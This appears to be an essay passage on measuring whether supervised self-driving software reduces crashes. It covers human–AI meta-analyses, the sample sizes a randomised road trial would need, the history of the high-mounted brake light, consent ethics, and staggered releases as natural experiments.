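When a car's software cannot safely drive alone, the right baseline is the human alone, because using the software alone is not an option. Once the software drives better than its supervisor, the software alone becomes a relevant baseline. Drivers who overrule it might then cause more crashes than they prevent, which would give a company a safety reason to remove them.

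These experiments are only a rough guide to driving. In more than 95% of the systems, a human received the AI's input and then made the final decision, which is very different from watching a car steer for an hour. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues, from the same set of studies, that most experiments gave people little chance to learn how to work with the AI. Practice might improve the results, as it may have done for the Swedish radiologists. But drivers can also learn how long they can ignore the road, as the Autopilot users whom Mueller and colleagues followed for a month did.

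A larger follow-up found the same pattern with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for experiments on generative AI, read the papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

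In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of a human and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that supervised driving may be a less effective combination, because the human has to watch the system do the whole job.

### How large a road trial would have to be

Suppose a company switches a feature on in a randomly chosen half of a group of cars, leaves it off in the rest and counts every major collision in both halves. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the total number of collisions it needs is approximately:

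events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln R)²

R is the rate ratio the trial should be able to detect, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a 20% fall in the rate, R is 0.8 and (ln R)² is 0.0498, so the trial needs about 630 events.

Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.51 major collisions per million miles in 2025. At 12,000 miles a year, that is 0.0061 per car per year. If the feature lowers the rate by 20% in half the cars, the average across all the cars is 0.0055, and observing 630 collisions would take about 115,000 car-years (630 ÷ 0.0055). The company could reach that total by running the trial for one year with 57,500 cars in each group. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller effect and for deaths, at a rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles.

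| Outcome | Fall to detect | Events needed | Car-years needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Major collisions | 20% | 630 | 115,000 |
| Major collisions | 10% | 2,800 | 490,000 |
| Deaths | 20% | 630 | 5.3 million |
| Deaths | 10% | 2,800 | 22.5 million |

The 10% rows apply when owners have the feature on for only half of the driving that produces crashes. This halves the effect, so the trial has to be about four times as large.

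A company like Tesla has enough cars to run the trial of major collisions. Its North American cars covered about 27 billion miles in the first ten months of 2025, which would take 2.7 million cars at this annual mileage. A trial of 115,000 cars would involve about 4% of them, while a trial of deaths would need all of them for two years. If Full Self-Driving halves major collisions while it is on, and owners used it for driving that would otherwise produce half of them, the total would fall by 25% and a trial of about 71,000 car-years would be enough.

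A smaller company could count minor collisions as well as major ones. Tesla's data contain about three minor collisions for every major one, so counting both would cut the 115,000 car-years to roughly 28,000 if the automation reduced both kinds equally.

### What happened to the third brake light

Fleet tests on about this scale have changed car design before. In the 1970s, researchers tested an extra brake light mounted high in the centre of a car's rear. *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp* (1981) describes a year-long test in which 5,400 telephone-company cars, half of them with the light, covered 55 million miles. Cars with the light had 53% fewer rear impacts while braking, the kind of crash the light might prevent.

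Kahane and Hertz (1998), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars*, report that the lamps reduced rear impacts of all kinds by about 35%, and taxi fleets in Washington and New York gave almost the same figure. NHTSA predicted a 33% reduction and required the lamp on all new cars from the 1986 model year. Its first evaluation, using police reports from the summer of 1986, found a reduction of only 15%. The long-run reduction, for 1989 to 1995, was 4.3%.

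Part of the gap may come from comparing crashes that fleet drivers reported with crashes that the police recorded. But Kahane and Hertz doubted that this could explain the whole decline, and suggested that drivers may have paid less attention to the lights once most cars had them. If so, the fleet test results were correct, but only for a time when the lights were still new to drivers. The lights also had little or no effect on fatal rear impacts at any time, even when they reduced crashes.

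The effect of supervised automation could change over time, so a trial needs to keep some cars without the feature for much longer than a month.

Recent trials of crash-avoidance equipment can be far too small to count crashes. In *A trial of retrofitted advisory collision avoidance technology in government fleet vehicles*, Transport for New South Wales fitted a warning system to 34 cars for seven months. If each car drove 12,000 miles a year and had major collisions at the rate for manually driven Teslas, the 34 cars between them would have had about an 11% chance of even one major collision during the trial.

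### Ethics and consent

Random assignment is easiest to justify when informed observers disagree about which treatment is better, as they do here. Tesla's figures suggest that its system halves major collisions, while Cicchino found no convincing benefit from earlier systems. It would be unfair to withhold a feature from owners who have paid for it, but a company could randomly choose who receives it among those who have not. Owners who received it could still leave it off, and analysis by assignment would still count them in the group given the feature.

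MASAI offers a model for consent. Sweden's ethics authority waived written consent, and women learned about the trial from their invitation letters and text messages. Anyone could opt out and receive ordinary screening, but only 0.2% did, so the participants closely resembled the people who would use the system in practice. A trial of volunteers from Tesla fan forums would still be a fair comparison, but its result might not apply to other drivers.

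Pedestrians and other drivers are a harder problem, because a road trial exposes them to any added risk and they cannot opt out. But they face the same risk when a company releases a feature to every customer at once, without a control group that could reveal the harm. A trial exposes them to fewer cars with the feature, and an independent board could watch the results and stop the trial early if collisions rose. In MASAI, the participating radiologists, apart from the trial's leader, did not learn the results of the interim safety analysis until enrolment had ended.

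The bigger obstacle may be commercial, because a company that already advertises its system as several times safer than a human has little to gain from a trial that could find a 10% benefit or none.

### Staggered releases and free trials

Carmakers can release software in waves, which could allow a randomised trial at almost no cost. Suppose a million randomly chosen cars receive a feature at the start of January and another million at the start of February. The two groups would provide two million car-months of data in January, or 167,000 car-years, which is enough to detect a 20% fall in major collisions when all of them are counted.

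The order of the waves has to be random. If the company starts with its newest cars or its most careful drivers, the comparison is again biased by selection. January's result would also cover only drivers who are new to the feature, so it would be better to hold back a smaller random group for a year. If the release updates a system that the cars already have, the comparison shows whether the new version is safer than the old one, but not whether either is safer than manual driving.

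Even a release that is not random can serve as a natural experiment, in which something other than the driver's choice decides who gets the feature. Evans used seven General Motors models that had antilock brakes as standard in the 1992 model year but did not offer them in 1991. In Texas, the 1992 cars had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry ones, while the 1991 cars had 1,219 and 4,865:

(579 ÷ 3,118) ÷ (1,219 ÷ 4,865) = 0.74

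That suggests 26% fewer wet-road crashes relative to dry ones, but the 1992 cars were also a year newer, and many missed some of the winter weather because they were not yet on the road in early 1992. To adjust for this, Evans made the same calculation for other cars of those two model years and got 0.90. Dividing 0.74 by 0.90 gives 0.82, or 18% fewer. Combining data from five states lowered the estimate to 10%. The method assumes that antilock brakes make no difference on dry roads.

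A manufacturer could avoid the timing problem by comparing cars with and without a new feature during the same weeks. It could also check whether the two groups had similar crash rates before the release. Evans could not do this because the cars came from the factory with different brakes.

Companies could also offer a feature free to randomly chosen owners and compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. Suppose 10% of owners would use the feature anyway, the offer raises this to 40%, and using it lowers an owner's crashes by 20%. Compared with no use at all, crashes would be 2% lower in the group without the offer and 8% lower in the group with it. The six-point difference comes from the 30% of owners who used the feature because of the offer, so the effect for them is 6 ÷ 30, or 20%. This assumes that the offer changes crashes only by getting more people to use the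 feature.

Free trials leave the choice to owners, but they need many more cars because most owners behave the same with or without the offer. Detecting the difference in this example would take about 1.35 million car-years. A one-month trial would need about 16 million cars, so a company would have to extend the offer well beyond a month or persuade far more owners to accept it. No manufacturer appears to have published crash results from a randomised release or a randomised free trial of supervised automation.
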